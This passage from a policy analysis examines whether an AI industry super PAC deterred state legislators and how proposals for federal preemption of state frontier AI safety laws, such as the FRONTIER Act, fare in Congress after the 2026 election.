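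Counting bills can also hide deterrence when interest in a subject is growing. In a hypothetical example, four legislators want to introduce frontier AI bills one year, and all four do. The next year, after alarming news about AI, ten want to, but a super PAC scares off four of them. The number of bills still rises from four to six. Public concern about AI did grow during 2026, and advocacy groups were offering legislators draft bills and lobbying help. Either could have raised the number of bills enough to hide some losses.

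Fiefia, Gounardes and Edly-Allen introduced bills despite the threat, so they are also a poor guide to how it affected their colleagues. Researchers would learn more by anonymously surveying members who considered a bill and dropped it, or by comparing members in difficult primaries with members in safe ones before and after November 2025.

The existing evidence therefore puts an upper limit on the deterrent effect. Deterrence did not stop legislation in the states where the industry planned to concentrate its efforts, and White House pressure explains the best-documented failure of a bill. Deterrence could still have kept individual legislators from acting in states with no established sponsor, where one person's decision can determine whether there is a bill.

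### Who will carry the bills in 2027

Three of the best-known legislators who wrote state AI laws are leaving their legislatures. All three ran for higher office, so their departures don't suggest that legislators are abandoning AI regulation. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in Congress, while Bores leaves the New York Assembly without a new office. The legislatures lose their experience, including Bores's training in computer science. The Assembly also loses Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Rutinel's departure matters less for catastrophic risk because Colorado's law is about discrimination.

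Several legislators could take over:

- Gounardes, who said after the RAISE Act compromise that he would try again to strengthen the law
- McNerney and Bauer-Kahan in California, whose new auditing system would make a mandatory audit bill easier to write
- Edly-Allen and Didech in Illinois, though Didech named medical care and education as the next areas for work
- Fiefia, who moves to the Utah Senate in January but still needs Republican leaders to allow a vote.

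None of them is as well known nationally as Wiener or Bores. That may make them less tempting targets, but it would also leave them more exposed if they were attacked, since fewer voters and donors know them.

Some updates to state AI safety laws no longer depend on a well-known sponsor. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), and a legislator who introduces one can present it as the state's own technical advice. New York's new office can also add reporting duties without a new bill. The industry could still lobby the governor who oversees that office, an approach that was effective against the RAISE Act. After Hochul signed the act, trade groups promised more pressure on lawmakers who regulate AI, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

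## Federal preemption as the other way to close the states

Technology companies that oppose state AI laws have to fight them one legislature at a time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

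One act of Congress could override every state AI law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Preemption would override even laws written by legislators in safe seats, who have little to fear from a super PAC. This gives Leading the Future a reason to spend on congressional candidates who have never been involved with a state AI bill.

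### What Leading the Future asks for

Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". He denied that it opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, was less accommodating, telling Jenkins that it was very difficult to combine protection with innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". The network also ran a $10 million issue campaign asking Congress to override state laws. Molly White's tracker, Citation Needed, describes pushing for such federal rules as the main work of American Mission, the network's Republican arm. White is a critic of the industry, but her description fits the campaign.

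The network is less specific about what the federal rules should require of developers. In May 2026 Vlasto promised Axios a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that would create jobs and help the country win the AI race.

The network's endorsements of the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law are a better guide to its position. But it endorsed the Illinois law only after the legislature had passed the bill, so it may tolerate audits without wanting Congress to require them.

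### From the moratorium to the executive order

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget reconciliation bill. Such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so the moratorium's supporters lost even though they did not need 60 votes. The count probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators often join the winning side once the result is clear. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress dropped similar language from the annual defence bill after state legislators and attorneys general objected, according to a coalition of advocacy groups in *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026).

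President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

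An executive order can instruct federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. The task force can sue a state. To win, it must persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. A federal agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it.

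The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on a broad reading of its powers. Broadband Breakfast reported that in July 2026 the agency sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC opposes preemption in general, but WLF, a legal foundation that favours free enterprise, also concluded that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise in Congress (WLF, 2026).

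A lawsuit can pressure a state before a judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. On 14 May 2026, with no ruling yet, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but the order of events does not prove it. The White House's letter against Utah's HB 286 also pressured a state's leaders, though it had no power to override the state's laws.

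### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

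The draft borrowed heavily from state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer" among its defined terms, all of which appear in the California and New York laws. Demand Progress's coalition agreed that the largest developers should be transparent, but argued that Congress could require this without banning state rules. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Doug Fiefia, also objected, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

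On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state frontier laws gives a regulator that power.

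Trahan began rewriting the bill after the election. She may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal safety duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
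| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Transparency from the largest developers, among others | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Audits, incident reports, safety assessments and emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker laws overridden | More incident reporting; disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement | Outline published, full text not released |

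The July version sets a ceiling in the three areas it covers, and Trahan's revision would set a floor. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. A ceiling that applied to existing laws would stop New York from enforcing its 72-hour deadline. A floor would let New York keep that deadline, and developers would also have to meet the 15-day deadline in states with no law of their own. The word "new" in the July bill could lead to lawsuits over whether the bill spares duties that states had already enacted.

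A floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York has a faster deadline, which Illinois might need to match, while Illinois requires audits and New York does not. A court could compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and the two methods might give different answers.

Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in 2027. The July version of the federal proposal would bar the bill's main duties on developers, but a federal law that only set minimum standards would leave those duties in place wherever they were stricter.

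### Sixty votes and a veto

Congress had not passed a preemption statute by early December 2026. Republicans keep their majorities until January, but Lau and colleagues describe a Congress occupied with computer chips, as members of both parties tried to add export limits to the defence bill. Preemption nearly went into the previous year's defence bill, so its supporters could try again before the session ends.

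From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The table shows how many members would have to cross party lines if everyone else voted with their party. It uses the seats decided by 1 December, when three House races were still open.

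| Stage | Safety bill that Trump opposes | Preemption bill that Democrats oppose |
|---|---|---|
| House majority (218) | None | 45 Democrats |
| Ending Senate debate (60) | 4 Republicans | 16 Democrats |
| Overriding a veto (67 and 290) | 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives | Not needed if Trump supports the bill |

A preemption bill without substantial safety rules therefore has little chance in the new Congress. Democratic leaders can also refuse to schedule it, and Republicans lose the reconciliation route they used in 2025, because the majority party writes those bills. But a strong federal safety law would be hard to pass too. Democrats could plausibly find the four Republican senators needed to reach 60 votes, since the FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties. Finding the eleven needed to override a Republican president's veto would be much harder.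 Abolishing the 60-vote rule would not stop the president from vetoing the bill.

The remaining route to preemption is a bargain between Congress and Trump. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to choose light-touch rules. Trump could also demand preemption in return for signing a safety bill. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

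Some supporters of regulation might accept such a trade. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who works on AI policy, saw "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which leaves room for preemption that comes with federal rules. The main danger to state laws in the next two years is probably a compromise in which Congress overrides them in exchange for federal rules that turn out weaker than they first appeared.

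Democratic control of the Senate would also change who writes the first draft of a federal bill. Senator Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In October she proposed going further than any state has, with federal safety standards and independent audits to verify that developers meet them before they release a model.

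Few people close to the debate expect quick results. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December discussion among Fiefia, CCIA president Matt Schruers, and EPIC director Alan Butler. Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive law could pass within a year, and Butler did not expect one to be signed in that time. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

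### What the backed candidates say about state laws

There is little sign that election money has changed anyone's position on preemption. Leading the Future's clearest ally on the issue is Obernolte, who co-wrote the year's main preemption proposals and already supported the idea. Fox News described the candidates that Leading the Future's network supported in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois as opponents of a patchwork of state rules, and the network may have chosen them for that reason.

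Other candidates it backed have been vaguer. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation, according to NDTV Profit. Ben McAdams of Utah called for federal guardrails so that AI develops "carefully and transparently", and warned that the technology "could also destroy our kids". In these statements, neither candidate said whether state laws should survive. McAdams could vote for either the July version of the FRONTIER Act or Trahan's revision without contradicting himself.

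Byron Donalds, who has publicly supported state regulation, would have no vote in Congress as governor of Florida, but he could sign the kind of state law that the network wants Congress to override.

Public First's candidates, including Valerie Foushee, also speak mostly about federal rules. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, wants national safety requirements with independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protection. A federal law with all of that would reduce the need for California's, so even he might face a hard choice if it also preempted state laws. Public First's spending also suits the vote counts that matter in the Senate and for overriding a veto, whether or not by design. In July it announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered allies on AI security.

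A proper test would compare how the same members voted before and after a network helped them. The 99–1 vote came about eight weeks before Leading the Future launched, and the 2026 bills have not yet led to another vote on the same question. The proposals have moved away from the network's goal, from a ten-year ban to a minimum standard that protects stricter state laws. The network's money may have slowed that shift, but the Democratic victory had a larger and more visible effect.

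The effects of lobbying are harder to separate from those of campaign spending, because a member of Congress who adopts the industry's view on preemption may have heard it first from a lobbyist. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms.

### The case for a single standard

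CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Schruers made a better argument on the December panel when he said that inconsistent rules are most expensive for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. For example, some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

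Those examples have little to do with the frontier AI laws, which are few and similar. The stronger case for a national standard on catastrophic risk is that the danger crosses state borders. A federal agency could work with the intelligence services, test models for weapons-related abilities using classified knowledge, and order a developer anywhere in the country to stop. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

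Opponents of preemption reply that it would take effect even if the federal rules were poor. California, New York and Illinois have the only binding frontier safety laws in the country. If Congress replaced them with a duty to publish a safety plan, Illinois would lose its audits and New York would lose its 72-hour deadline. If the administration then chose not to enforce the federal law, the states could not enforce their own laws instead. Fixing the federal law would require another 60 votes in the Senate, whereas California can amend its law every year. Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze, telling the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

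Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest protections any state has adopted and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Companies would then have a common standard in practice, set at the level of the strictest state, because few states would have a reason to go further. CCIA's or Leading the Future's response to this proposal would be a good test of how much each objects to differences among state laws and how much to the rules themselves.

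OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. A mandatory federal law could still either let states pass stricter rules or bar them from doing so, and that choice matters as much to the states as the duties the law contains.
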